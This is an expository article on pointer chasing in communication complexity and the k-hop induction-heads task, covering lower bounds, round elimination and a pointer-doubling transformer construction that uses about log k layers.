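# Pointer chasing and k-hop induction heads as models of multi-step in-context reasoning

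## The two problems and how a transformer reads its input

Pointer chasing is a problem in theoretical computer science. Each entry in a table gives the entry to visit next, and the solver starts at a fixed entry and follows k of these pointers in a row. Christos Papadimitriou and Michael Sipser introduced the problem in 1982 to study how much two people must communicate when each holds half of the pointers.

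The k-hop induction-heads task applies the same idea to transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. The input is a string of symbols. The network takes the last symbol, finds where it occurred before, and reads the symbol that came next. It then looks up that symbol in the same way, and continues until it has made k lookups, called hops. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) defined the task in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* to compare transformers with other kinds of networks. They also showed how to write a pointer-chasing problem as an input to the task.

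Ordinary questions often require dependent lookups, where each lookup uses the result of the previous one. For example, someone who reads that John's mother is Helen and that Helen is a doctor must first identify John's mother as Helen to work out what she does for a living. A transformer applies a fixed number of processing steps before it produces a word, which raises the question of how many dependent lookups it can perform in those steps.

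### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes as input a sequence of N tokens, which are words, pieces of words or (in the examples below) single letters. At each position, the network keeps a list of m numbers with p bits each, where m is the width. At the start, the list at position i encodes only the token at that position and its place in the sequence. Information about the rest of the input can reach the list only through attention.

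An attention head is a soft lookup. Each position computes three vectors from its list of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the inner product of the query at position i with the key at every position j, and turns these scores into weights:

weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_t exp(q_i · k_t)

output(i) = Σ_j weight(i, j) · v_j

The weights are positive and sum to one, so position i receives an average of the values, and the positions whose keys best fit its query contribute most. The exponential concentrates the weight on the highest scores. If one of 100 positions has a score of 10 and the rest have 0, the best match gets 99.6% of the weight. Sanford and colleagues proved that when the best match's score is higher than the others by a large enough margin, a head with suitably rescaled scores returns exactly the value at that position after rounding. In the theory, a head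 can therefore act as a lookup that finds the position with the right key and copies its value.

A layer has H heads that run in parallel, and it adds their outputs to the list already at each position. A further computation then acts on each position separately. The formal model used for most of the results on the k-hop task lets this computation be any function and limits only how positions exchange information. This assumption makes impossibility proofs stronger, because they hold whatever function each position computes, but it makes constructions somewhat weaker, because the required function may be hard for a real network to compute.

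The depth of a transformer is its number of layers, L. All positions work in parallel within a layer, and the layers run one after another, so sequential work has to happen across layers. In one layer, each of H heads delivers m numbers of p bits to a position, so the position can receive mHp bits. Here, the size of the transformer means this product, mHp. The usual assumption is that p is a small multiple of log N, which is about the number of bits needed to write down a position's number (17 bits are enough for 100,000 positions).

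If a transformer's width were as large as N, a single position could collect the entire input and compute the answer to any task with one unrestricted function. The results therefore concern transformers whose size grows much more slowly than the input. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, call a transformer small if mHp grows more slowly than every fixed positive power of N, and large if it grows at least as fast as some such power. The motivation is practical, since a model's number of parameters stays the same however long the prompt gets.

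Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets position i read only from positions 1 to i. Transformers with this mask are called decoder-only, and the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families are all based on this design. An encoder, such as the older model BERT, has no causal mask, so every position can read from every other. With a causal mask, when a prompt states its facts first and its question last, what the network computes at the positions of the facts cannot depend on the question. Only the positions from the question onward can combine the two.

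The last distinction is between answering in a single pass and answering with a chain of thought. In a single pass, the network runs its L layers once and produces the answer token. With a chain of thought, it first writes reasoning tokens. Each new token is added to the end of the input, and all L layers run again to produce the next one, so an intermediate result from the last layer can be fed back into the first. Chen and colleagues describe this as extra computation space. It makes a big difference for multi-hop questions, since a model that has written down "Helen" has only one lookup left to do.

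### The induction head

Transformers learn on their own to look up how a repeated pattern continued earlier in the input. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies the attention heads that do this and calls them induction heads. After an input of the form [A][B] … [A], an induction head raises the probability of [B]. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat on the mat". For large models, the paper defines induction heads by two behaviours on a repeated string of random tokens. The head attends back to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and it makes that token more likely as output (copying).

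The mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. In the first layer, a head at each position copies in the previous token, so the position of B also carries the information that A came before it. In the second layer, the query from the final A matches positions whose previous token was A, so the head attends to B and copies it. One layer can't work this way because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, B and the second A initially share no information. The rule works for any A and B because it looks B up in the prompt, without needing statistics about which words tend to go together.

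It is less settled how much of a language model's behaviour induction heads explain. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers over the course of training, running more than 50,000 experiments that each switched off a single head. They argued that induction heads might be the main source of in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use the prompt to improve its predictions. They graded their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models and mostly correlational for large ones. Later work offers a rival candidate, function-vector heads, which pass along a compact representation of the task, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares the two. The dispute matters fairly little for multi-hop retrieval, because trained models do perform the single lookup, and the k-hop task uses that lookup as its unit to test what happens when several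 have to be chained.

### The k-hop task, exactly

Write the input as X = X_1 X_2 … X_N. One hop from position i is the function

find^1(i) = the largest j ≤ i with X_{j−1} = X_i, or 0 if there is no such j.

In words, find^1(i) is the position right after the most recent earlier occurrence of the token at i. Further hops repeat the same function:

find^k(i) = find^1(find^{k−1}(i)).

The k-hop answer at position i is the token at position find^k(i), or the symbol ⊥ ("undefined") if the chain ends before k hops. The full task is to compute this answer at every position, though many of the lower bounds use only the last position. When k = 1, this is the plain induction-head task, which some papers call associative recall.

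Sanford and colleagues illustrate the definition with the string "baebcabebdea":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |

The first hop starts from the final a, at position 12. The earlier a's are at positions 2 and 6, and the more recent is at 6, so the hop lands on position 7, which holds b. The earlier b's are at positions 1 and 4, and the more recent is at 4, so the second hop lands on position 5, which holds c. There is no c before position 5, so the third hop is undefined. The answers for one, two and three hops are b, c and ⊥.

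The second hop must search from position 7, where the first hop landed. A solver that kept only the letter b from the first hop and searched again from the end of the string would find the b at position 9 and wrongly answer d, the letter after it. Each hop must therefore pass its position to the next hop, which searches from there for the letter at that position.

Each hop moves left, except at a doubled letter. If X_{i−1} = X_i, then find^1(i) = i, and every further hop stays at i. In a uniformly random string over four letters, about one position in four is stuck in this way, so most long chains would stop moving after a few hops, and a nominal 30-hop problem would be far easier than it looks. Testing many hops properly therefore requires strings built for the purpose, such as the 32-hop strings of 256 tokens over four letters in *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026).

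A "k-th order" induction head, as in *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), generalizes the induction head differently from a k-hop head. It matches the last k tokens instead of just the last one, then does a single lookup. Two layers are enough for any k.

### Pointer chasing, exactly

In the two-party version, the players go by the names Alice and Bob. Alice holds a table f_A with n entries and Bob holds a table f_B with n entries; each entry is a number from 1 to n. Following the definition in Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, the walk starts at 1 and uses the two tables in turn:

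pt_0 = 1

pt_r = f_A(pt_{r−1}) if r is odd, and f_B(pt_{r−1}) if r is even.

The goal is to find pt_k, or some simple function of it such as whether it is odd. A small case with n = 4:

| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_A (Alice) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| f_B (Bob) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Alice's table sends 1 to 3, Bob's sends 3 to 2, Alice's sends 2 to 1, and Bob's sends 1 to 4. With k = 4, the answer is 4.

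In *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction*, Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025) draw the problem as two columns of n dots, with one arrow from each dot to a dot in the other column. Alice knows the arrows from left to right, Bob knows those from right to left, and they want to find where a k-step walk from a fixed dot on Alice's side ends. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (2025) merges Alice's and Bob's tables into a single function on 2n entries, whose first half points into the second half and whose second half points back. Pointer chasing is then the repeated application of this function.

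Alice and Bob can solve pointer chasing in k rounds, where each round is one message of about log n bits. Alice announces f_A(1), Bob looks that up and announces the result, and they continue in turn. The problem is interesting when they have fewer than k rounds or the wrong person has to speak first. Fischer and colleagues describe it as a standard way to show that certain tasks must be solved "step by step". In a transformer, positions exchange a limited number of bits in each layer, much like Alice and Bob do in each round. In both problems, the question is whether a long chain of dependent lookups fits into a short series of such exchanges.

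### Writing pointers as a string

To turn a pointer problem into a k-hop input, write each pointer as a pair of tokens, source then target, and put the starting entry at the very end. Because hops move left, the pointers for the last step have to come first. Take the chain a→b, b→c, c→d, d→e. Listing the last pointer first gives de, cd, bc, ab, and adding the start a gives the string "decdbcaba":

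| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | e | c | d | b | c | a | b | a |

From the final a, four hops lead to b at position 8, c at 6, d at 4 and e at 2. If the pointers came in their natural order, the string would be "abbccddea". The first hop would still lead to b, now at position 2, but there is no earlier b, so the chain would end there.

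Real instances have many entries per table, and only one entry in each table is on the path. With two entries per table, let the first table be a→d, b→c and the second be c→e, d→f. The string is "cedfadbc" followed by the start. Two hops from b lead to c and then e, while two hops from a lead to d and then f. The last token therefore determines which pointers matter, but a causal mask prevents the network from using that token when it processes the earlier ones.

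The one restriction is that no two entries in a table may share a target. Suppose the first table were a→c, b→c. The string with start b is then "cedfacbcb", and the first hop correctly lands on the c at position 8. But the nearest earlier c is at position 6, as the target of the other pointer, so the second hop lands on b instead of e. Sanford and colleagues avoid this by encoding a version of pointer chasing in which each step has its own table and each table is a perfect matching, so every target occurs exactly once. They also alternate between two sets of labels from one table to the next, which keeps the labels of neighbouring steps from colliding.

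The input contains k tables of n pointers, with two tokens per pointer, plus one token for the start, so its length is N = 2kn + 1. This is longer than the original two-party problem seems to need, since Alice and Bob hold only 2n pointers between them. The input is longer because hops only move left. The walk can use the same pointer of f_A at steps 1 and 3, but it cannot go back to the right to reread it, so the string needs a separate copy of f_A for every odd step and of f_B for every even step.

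With this encoding, anything that solves the k-hop task on strings of length 2kn + 1 also solves k-step pointer chasing on matchings with n entries, so a proof that pointer chasing needs a lot of communication also limits any method that solves k-hop with little communication. The two problems are also connected in the other direction, though more loosely, because the function find^1 is a pointer table with one entry for each of the N positions. The transformer is not given this table and has to work it out from the string first, which is the job of an induction head.

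### From everyday questions to the formal task

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, connected pointer chasing with ordinary prompts. Their prompt lists sentences such as "the mother of John is Helen", then sentences such as "Helen is a doctor", and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. All the facts are in the prompt. Hsu, Sanford and Telgarsky, in the slides for *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, compare the same question with the 2-hop task but list the professions first, which is the order the k-hop definition needs. With the sentences reduced to their key words, "Helen doctor John Helen John" leads from John to Helen to doctor, while "John Helen Helen doctor John" stops at Helen.

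The formal task keeps the essential dependence between the steps, since the second lookup can't start without the result of the first. It also requires the facts to come from the context. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates this case from questions whose facts a model stored in its parameters during training, where the model might simply remember the final answer. The formal task rules this out by using arbitrary letters in a fresh string.

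The abstraction leaves out most of the linguistic detail in a question. A model that reads prose has to recognize that "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen, John's mother" state the same fact. Peng and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming "simple, unambiguous language", and the k-hop task has no sentences at all. The abstraction also removes ambiguity. If a prompt mentions two people called Helen, a reader has to work out which one is meant, whereas the k-hop rule always takes the most recent match.

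The k-hop task also removes the choice of relation, which may be its largest simplification. Every hop uses the same relation, "comes right after". The question about John needs "mother of" for the first step and "profession of" for the second, and if the prompt also names Helen's sister, the second lookup has to pass over that name. A k-hop string contains many pairs that lie off the path, but the rule allows exactly one position for each hop, so none of these distractors is a possible answer. In prose, distractors can interfere. Guo and colleagues found that several openly available language models from 2023 and 2024 could answer a two-hop question when it appeared alone, but fell back to guessing when the prompt contained a second chain of the same kind.

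So if a transformer of a given depth cannot follow k pointers in a bare string, it cannot reliably answer a class of prose questions that includes this task as a special case, at least on the hardest inputs. A transformer that can follow the pointers may still answer prose questions incorrectly because it fails to interpret the wording.

The most obvious method uses one layer to copy each token to its right-hand neighbour and then one layer for each hop, for a total of k + 1 layers. Only one position needs to follow the whole chain, but all the others compute at the same time, each with its own first pointer to follow, and it is not obvious whether their work can reduce the number of layers. Does a small transformer that answers in a single pass need about k layers to follow k pointers, about log k, or a fixed number independent of k?

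## How much communication pointer chasing needs

For the two-party problem, researchers know almost exactly how much communication an extra round saves. If Alice speaks first and the players have k rounds, they can follow k pointers with about k log n bits (all logarithms here are base 2). With one round fewer, they need at least on the order of n/k bits, which is far more unless k is large. For tables of about a million entries and 16 pointers, the players need about 320 bits with 16 rounds but something like 65,000 with 15.

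### Three ways to count the cost

A protocol is a set of rules that Alice and Bob agree on before they see their tables. The rules determine each message from the speaker's table and the messages so far. The protocol's communication is the total number of bits they send in the worst case.

A deterministic protocol must give the right answer for every pair of tables. In a randomized protocol, the players share a long string of random bits, and for every pair of tables they must be right with some fixed probability, usually at least 2/3. Distributional complexity concerns deterministic protocols run on random tables, typically with every entry independent and uniform. The protocol must be right with probability at least 2/3 over the choice of tables.

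A distributional lower bound is the strongest of the three. If a randomized protocol is right with probability 2/3 on every input, it is also right with probability 2/3 on average over random tables, so some fixed choice of its random bits gives a deterministic protocol that does at least as well on average. Therefore, if no deterministic protocol with little communication can reach that average, no randomized protocol with little communication can be right with probability 2/3 on every input.

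The obvious protocol, in which the players take turns announcing the next entry, fails if they have only k − 1 rounds, or if they have k rounds but Bob must go first. These restrictions are nearly the same, because Bob can open with a meaningless bit, leaving k − 1 rounds with Alice first. A lower bound for k rounds with Bob first therefore also applies to k − 1 rounds with Alice first, up to that one bit. These round counts assume that the answer must appear in the messages. Some papers let the player who receives the last message compute the answer without sending it, which shifts k by one.

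The case k = 2 shows why it matters who speaks first. Suppose Bob must send his only message before he knows where Alice's pointer leads, and Alice must then say whether f_B(f_A(1)) is odd. Bob's table can have any of 2^n patterns of odd and even entries. If he sends fewer than n bits, two different patterns produce the same message, and Alice will be wrong about one of them when her pointer leads to an entry where they differ. So Bob must send n bits, about a million for n = 2^20, whereas 40 bits are enough if Alice speaks first. Papadimitriou and Sipser proved a bound of order n for this case and conjectured that protocols with k − 1 rounds also need order n bits for every fixed k.

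### The bounds from 1982 to 2025

Pavol Duris, Zvi Galil and Georg Schnitger confirmed the conjecture in 1984 with a deterministic lower bound of order n/k². In *Rounds in communication complexity revisited*, Nisan and Wigderson (1993) raised this to order n − k log n and proved a lower bound of order n/k² − k log n for randomized protocols. For fixed k, having one fewer round therefore increases the communication required exponentially, from a multiple of log n to a multiple of n, even for randomized protocols.

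The randomized bound took longer to settle. In Fischer and colleagues' list of earlier results, the first bound of order n/k is Hartmut Klauck's, from 2000. According to Yehudayoff (2020), in *Pointer chasing via triangular discrimination*, Klauck observed that Nisan and Wigderson's deterministic proof already implied this bound. Yao's principle, a general theorem, then guarantees that some distribution of tables is hard, but it doesn't identify the distribution. Yehudayoff proved a bound of n/(1000k) − k log n bits for uniformly random tables. Mao and colleagues removed the subtracted term and proved a bound of order n/k + k for the same distribution.

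For deterministic protocols, the lower bound that Nisan and Wigderson proved in full has a subtracted k log n term. They wrote that removing this term would take a more delicate argument, which they only sketched. Viola's *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (2025) proves in about a page that these protocols must communicate at least n/8 bits, whatever k is.

| Result | Kind of cost | Rounds | Lower bound, up to constant factors |
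|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and Sipser, 1982 | deterministic, k = 2 | one message | n |
| Duris, Galil and Schnitger, 1984 | deterministic | k − 1 | n/k² |
| Nisan and Wigderson | deterministic | k, Bob first | n − k log n |
| Nisan and Wigderson | randomized | k, Bob first | n/k² − k log n |
| Klauck, 2000 | randomized | k, Bob first | n/k + k |
| Yehudayoff | uniformly random tables | k, Bob first | n/k − k log n |
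| Mao and colleagues | uniformly random tables | k − 1, Alice first | n/k + k |
| Viola | deterministic | k, wrong party first | n |
| Fischer and colleagues | randomized | unlimited | k log(n/k) |

The "+ k" in two of these rows depends on the protocol using exactly the stated number of rounds. Every round contains at least one bit, so k − 1 rounds take at least k − 1 bits even if the messages are useless. This minimum doesn't apply to a protocol that uses at most k − 1 rounds, because it may stop early. Alice could, for example, send her whole table in a single message. Fischer and colleagues point out that the two proofs then give only n/k, which makes little difference when k is small but leaves almost no bound for long chains.

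The cost also depends on the form of the answer. Most of the bounds in the table hold even if the players only have to say whether the last entry is odd. If they have to name the entry in full and k is fixed, the deterministic cost with Bob speaking first is of order n · log^(k−1) n, where log^(k−1) means taking the logarithm k − 1 times. *Disjointness*, a set of lecture notes by Radhakrishnan and Sanyal (2011), proves this bound, which is originally due to Ponzio, Radhakrishnan and Venkatesh. For k = 2 the cost is of order n log n, so sending Bob's whole table is optimal up to a constant factor. For k = 3 it falls to n log log n. The logarithmic factor shrinks quickly as k grows, and for n = 2^20 it is close to 1 at k = 5.

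### A protocol that saves a round

Nisan and Wigderson also found a good protocol with k − 1 rounds. As Mao and colleagues describe it, Alice and Bob use their shared random bits to pick a set I of 10n/k entry numbers. Alice includes her table's values at these entries in her first message, and Bob includes his table's values in his. They don't have to send the entry numbers, since both can read them from the shared random string. They then follow the pointers as usual until the walk lands in I.

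Suppose Alice is about to announce an entry in I. She already knows where Bob's table leads from there, so she can take his step and her own next one, then announce where that ends. Her one message covers three steps, which puts the players two rounds ahead. They need this to happen only once. The walk lands on roughly k entries, each with a 10/k chance of being in I, so the chance that none of them is in I is about e^−10, or 1 in 22,000. If none is, the players give up. Returning to an earlier entry also helps, because both players have already heard where that entry leads.

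Sharing the entries takes 2 · (10n/k) · log n bits and announcing the pointers takes about k log n, so the total is of order (n/k + k) log n. The lower bound is n/k + k, so no protocol can improve on this by more than a factor of log n and a constant. The n/k term arises because the players have k chances to hit the set I, each with probability |I|/n, so they need |I| to be about n/k to have a good chance of a hit.

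But the constants matter for short chains. At n = 2^20 and k = 16, the set I would contain 62.5% of all entries. Sending those entries' values from both tables would take 26 million bits, more than the 21 million bits in one whole table. Mao and colleagues mention a simpler protocol for the odd-or-even version. The players first send the parity of every entry, so whoever announces the next-to-last pointer can also announce the answer. When k = 16, the last pointer is in Bob's table, so only his parities are needed, and they take about a million bits.

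Klauck, Nayak and colleagues (2006), in *Interaction in Quantum Communication*, shrank the log n factor. In their protocol, Bob sends only the first few bits of each shared pointer. When the walk reaches one of these pointers, those bits narrow its next position to a small group of entries. Alice then sends a slightly longer prefix of each pointer in that group, which narrows the following position further, and they continue until only one entry remains. For all but very small k, this reduces the cost to order (n/k + k) log k. At k = 16, the factor of 20 becomes a factor of 4, ignoring constants. The same paper shows that, for fixed k, even a quantum protocol must send on the order of n quantum bits if it has one round too few.

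### Round elimination

Most of the lower bounds come from round elimination, an induction on the number of rounds. The argument starts by assuming that a low-communication protocol exists, then removes one message and one pointer to get a low-communication protocol for a shorter chain. If this step can be repeated until no messages are left and the answer is still uncertain, the original protocol can't exist.

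Viola's proof is the easiest to follow. Suppose Bob speaks first, although the walk starts in Alice's table, and the whole protocol uses at most n/8 bits.

1. Bob's first message has t bits. Keep only the tables for which he sends his most common message. At least a fraction 2^−t of his tables are left.

2. This may have made some of Bob's entries predictable. Call an entry alive if each of its possible values has probability below 2/n, which is twice the probability under a uniform choice. If an entry is not alive, keep only the tables where it has its most likely value, and treat it as fixed from then on. Repeat until all the other entries are alive.

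3. Count how many entries this can fix. Define the density as the number of remaining tables divided by the number of ways to fill in the unfixed entries. Fixing an entry keeps at least 2/n of the tables, while the number of ways to fill in the rest falls by a factor of n, so the density at least doubles. It can never exceed 1, and the arithmetic leaves room for at most n/4 fixed entries.

4. Alice's first pointer is alive, so it leads to one of Bob's fixed entries with probability at most (n/4) · (2/n) = 1/2. Some alive entry of Bob's must therefore still be a reasonably likely target. Keep only those of Alice's tables whose first pointer leads there.

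The chain is now one step shorter and starts at an alive entry in Bob's table. Alice speaks next and is the wrong player, so the same argument applies again with the roles reversed. After the last message, the answer depends on an entry that is still alive. Either answer, odd or even, covers n/2 values, each with probability below 2/n. Whichever answer is given is therefore right with probability below 1, so it is wrong for some of the remaining tables.

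Step 4 may keep as few as one in 2n of Alice's tables. It also fixes one of her entries, which reduces the number of possible tables by a factor of n, so the density falls only by a factor of 2, or one bit. Bob's message contained at least one bit, so the induction can absorb this loss. The final bound therefore avoids the k log n term that a loss of log n bits in every round would add.

The randomized proofs can't simply choose the most convenient message and pointer each time, because they have to work on average over random tables. Yehudayoff's proof keeps track of how far the next pointer is from uniform, given everything revealed so far. It counts as revealed both the messages and the earlier pointers on the walk. If the protocol sends ℓ bits, the messages carry at most ℓ bits of information and the pointers at most k log n. Spread over n independent entries, this is on average at most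 (ℓ + k log n)/n bits per entry. The proof shows that the distance from uniform grows by at most 12 times this amount in each round, so after k rounds it is at most

12k(ℓ + k log n)/n.

To be right on 2/3 of the tables, the players must bring the distance to about 1/81. Solving for ℓ gives roughly n/(972k) − k log n, which the theorem rounds to n/(1000k) − k log n. The subtracted term comes from the analysis, which counts log n bits for each pointer even if the players never announced it. For n = 2^20, this term makes the bound negative, and therefore vacuous, for k ≥ 8.

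The difference between Nisan and Wigderson's n/k² and Yehudayoff's n/k comes from how the proofs measure distance between probability distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, e bits of information can shift a distribution by about √e. If every round adds a shift of √(ℓ/n), k rounds can add up to a constant once ℓ reaches n/k². Yehudayoff used triangular discrimination, the sum over all outcomes of (p − q)²/(p + q), where p and q are an outcome's probabilities under the two distributions. This measure grows in proportion to the information rather than its square root, so ℓ has to reach n/k.

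### Gadgetless lifting

In Nisan and Wigderson's protocol, Alice and Bob exchange only the values of individual table entries. Mao and colleagues prove their bound by showing that no other kind of message helps much more on this problem. Their method adapts lifting theorems, which turn lower bounds for simple query algorithms into lower bounds for communication. Ordinary lifting theorems apply only to functions that contain a special component called a gadget. Pointer chasing has no gadget, so Mao and colleagues call their version gadgetless.

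The proof follows a protocol bit by bit and tracks which pairs of tables are consistent with the messages so far. After each bit, it divides the speaker's remaining tables into groups. Within a group, some entries have a single known value, and the rest are dense, meaning almost as unpredictable as at the start, both individually and in combination. A dense entry takes any particular value with probability at most 1.08/n, compared with 1/n for a uniform one.

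The proof also has to account for the walk's current position, which is where older proofs lost log n bits per round. When a round ends, Mao and colleagues split the tables by whether the next pointer is odd or even, which reveals at most one bit. But an entry with only n/2 possible values left is no longer dense, so the division into groups has to fix it to a single value, which reveals the whole pointer. As in Viola's proof, fixing an entry also removes it from the count of what is still undetermined, so the bound doesn't lose all log n bits of its value. It loses about one extra bit per round, or k bits in total. A protocol with exactly k − 1 rounds sends at least k − 1 bits anyway, so this changes only the constant.

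It remains to count known entries. If the protocol sends c bits, the tables become more predictable by at most about 3c bits on average, including the charges above. Every entry that becomes known uses up at least 0.1 bits of this, so on average there are at most 30c known entries. The players gain an advantage only if the walk lands on an entry that is already known. This happens with probability at most 1.08/n per known entry in each round, and so with probability at most 1.08(k − 1) · 30c/n over the whole protocol. If it never happens, the last pointer is still dense, and the players are right about its parity with probability at most 0.54. Altogether,

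probability of a right answer ≤ 0.54 + 32.4(k − 1)c/n.

For this to reach 2/3, c must be at least 0.0039 · n/(k − 1). The proof and the protocol that saves a round both depend on the players knowing an entry before the walk reaches it. They have about k chances for this to happen, so they need to know on the order of n/k entries.

With n = 2^20 and k = 16, n/k is 65,536, but this is an order of magnitude, not a proved minimum. With the constant that Mao and colleagues prove, 15 rounds are guaranteed to need only about 273 bits, fewer than the 320 bits that the obvious protocol needs with 16 rounds. The constant stops mattering for larger tables. At n = 2^30 and k = 16, the same formula guarantees about 279,000 bits, compared with 480 for the obvious protocol. For deterministic protocols, the gap is already clear at n = 2^20. Sixteen rounds take 320 bits, while fifteen take at least about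 131,000 by Viola's theorem and at most about a million by the parity protocol.

### Chains longer than √n

Losing a round matters less as the chain gets longer. With k − 1 rounds, Nisan and Wigderson's protocol uses on the order of (n/k) log n + k log n bits, while the obvious k-round protocol uses on the order of k log n. Once k passes √n (1,024 for n = 2^20), the k log n term is larger, so k − 1 rounds are nearly as good as k.

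Uniformly random tables also stop being hard at around this length. Each step lands on a random entry, so, as in the birthday problem, a repeat becomes likely after roughly √n steps. For n = 2^20, the chance that the walk has revisited an entry of the same table is about 22% after 1,024 steps and 98% after 4,096. After a repeat, the walk goes around a cycle whose pointers Alice and Bob have already heard, so they can work out where step k will land without sending anything more. A lower bound that keeps growing with k therefore needs tables chosen to avoid early cycles.

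Fischer and colleagues constructed such tables and proved that pointer chasing requires on the order of k log(n/k) bits even with unlimited rounds. They started from another communication problem, in which Bob has m blocks of r bits each and Alice has picked one position in each block without knowing the bit there. Alice and Bob want to know whether any picked bit is 1. Mihai Patrascu had proved that this takes on the order of m log r bits for any number of rounds.

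To turn this into pointer chasing, let Alice's table lead from the first entry of each block to the position she picked. Bob's table leads from there to the first entry of the next block if his bit at that position is 0, and to a special "found" entry if it is 1. The "found" entry points to itself in both tables, and so does a "not found" entry after the last block. A walk of 2m steps then ends at "found" exactly when one of the picked bits is 1. The tables have about rm entries, so with k = 2m, any protocol for pointer chasing must send on the order of k log(n/k) bits.

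Combined with the earlier results, this gives a bound of order n/k + k log(n/k) for protocols that use at most k − 1 rounds. For n = 2^20 and k = 2^15, ignoring constants, n/k is only 32 bits, while k log(n/k) is about 164,000 bits, a quarter of the 655,000 that the obvious protocol uses. The result also shows that the log n factor in Nisan and Wigderson's protocol, which Mao and colleagues had conjectured to be unnecessary, is necessary when k grows like a fixed power of n between √n and n.

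The random-table shortcut depends on reusing the same two tables. In the string version for transformers, each step has its own table, so returning to a label at a later step gives a fresh pointer and the walk doesn't get caught in a cycle. A more important difference is the number of parties. Alice and Bob each hold a whole table and only one of them speaks at a time, whereas a transformer's positions work in parallel. When many machines hold the pointers and all send messages at once, the standard method of pointer doubling follows a chain of about n pointers in about log n rounds, as *CLIQUE HERE* notes. The two-party bounds alone therefore don't show that a transformer needs k layers.

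## How a transformer can follow k pointers in about log k layers

A transformer can follow k pointers without needing a separate layer for each one. Sanford and colleagues constructed a decoder-only transformer for the k-hop task with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down), one head per layer, and a width that doesn't depend on the input length. It uses pointer doubling, in which every position follows its own chain and each new layer doubles the number of hops covered. For 1,024 hops this takes 12 layers, compared with 1,025 for the obvious method of adding a layer for each hop.

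### The construction, layer by layer

The first two layers form an ordinary induction head at every position. Layer 1 copies the previous token into each position, and layer 2 finds the first hop. Position i then stores the number find^1(i) and the token at that position, or 0 if there is no match.

From layer 3 on, the network doesn't have to search for matching tokens again. Position i reads the position that its pointer names and copies the pointer stored there. If every pointer covers r hops before a layer, it covers 2r hops afterwards, because

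find^{2r}(i) = find^r(find^r(i)).

The pointers therefore cover one hop after layer 2, two after layer 3, four after layer 4 and 2^(L−2) after layer L. On the string "decdbcaba", whose last token starts the chain a→b→c→d→e, the positions store the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | e | c | d | b | c | a | b | a |
| Layer 1: token to the left | – | d | e | c | d | b | c | a | b |
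| Layer 2: pointer, 1 hop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Layer 3: pointer, 2 hops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Layer 4: pointer, 4 hops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In layer 3, position 9 reads position 8 and copies its pointer, 6. In layer 4, it reads position 6, which by then points to position 2. The token there is e, so four layers have done four hops.

The transformer needs fewer layers because position 6 joined the third and fourth hops of the chain in layer 3, while position 9 was joining the first and second. Position 6 had no information about the question, since the last token lies to its right. Position 8 also computed a two-hop pointer, which the answer doesn't use. In a string with many pointers off the path, almost all of the lookups go unused, but they add no depth because a transformer runs every position through every layer anyway.

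A chain that keeps moving left through an input of N tokens must end within N hops. For an input of 100,000 tokens, 19 layers are therefore enough for any number of hops.

### How one head finds the right position

Each head has to single out one position among N using only a few numbers. Sanford and colleagues place the positions around a circle, with position j at the angle 2πj/N. The key at position j is the coordinates of its point, (cos 2πj/N, sin 2πj/N), and the query is the coordinates of the point for the stored pointer. Their inner product is the cosine of the angle between the two points, which is 1 at the position the pointer refers to and smaller everywhere else.

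The correct position scores only about 20/N² higher than the positions on either side of it. With N = 100, it scores 1 and they score 0.998. The head has to multiply its scores by a factor somewhat larger than N² before the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the correct position. Writing down a factor of that size takes a little over 2 log N bits, so the construction needs precision of order log N.

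The search in layer 2 uses the same trick, with a separate arc of the circle for each symbol. The key at j lies on the arc for the token to the left of j, and the query at i lies on the arc for the token at i. The distance of each along its arc depends on its position number. The nearest key on the query's arc is then the most recent match, and an extra default key receives the attention weight if there is no match. The arcs in the published version touch, which is a small flaw because a query near the end of one arc can lie closer to an early key on the next arc than to its own match. Leaving a gap one arc long between neighbouring arcs fixes this without changing the width.

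### When k is not a power of two

Doubling alone works only when k is a power of two. For other values, Sanford and colleagues write k in binary and give each position a second pointer, which advances by each power of two that makes up k. Their proof contains a slip, because at the layer where the second pointer should advance by 2^(ℓ−1) hops, the pointer available to it covers only 2^(ℓ−2).

The problem already appears at k = 3, where the formula gives ⌊log₂ 3⌋ + 2 = 3 layers. After layer 2, every pointer covers one hop. The single lookup in layer 3 can join only two of these pointers, so the construction ends up one hop short. A fourth layer fixes this. After layer 3, each position can keep both its one-hop and its two-hop pointer, and in layer 4 it copies the one-hop pointer from the position two hops away.

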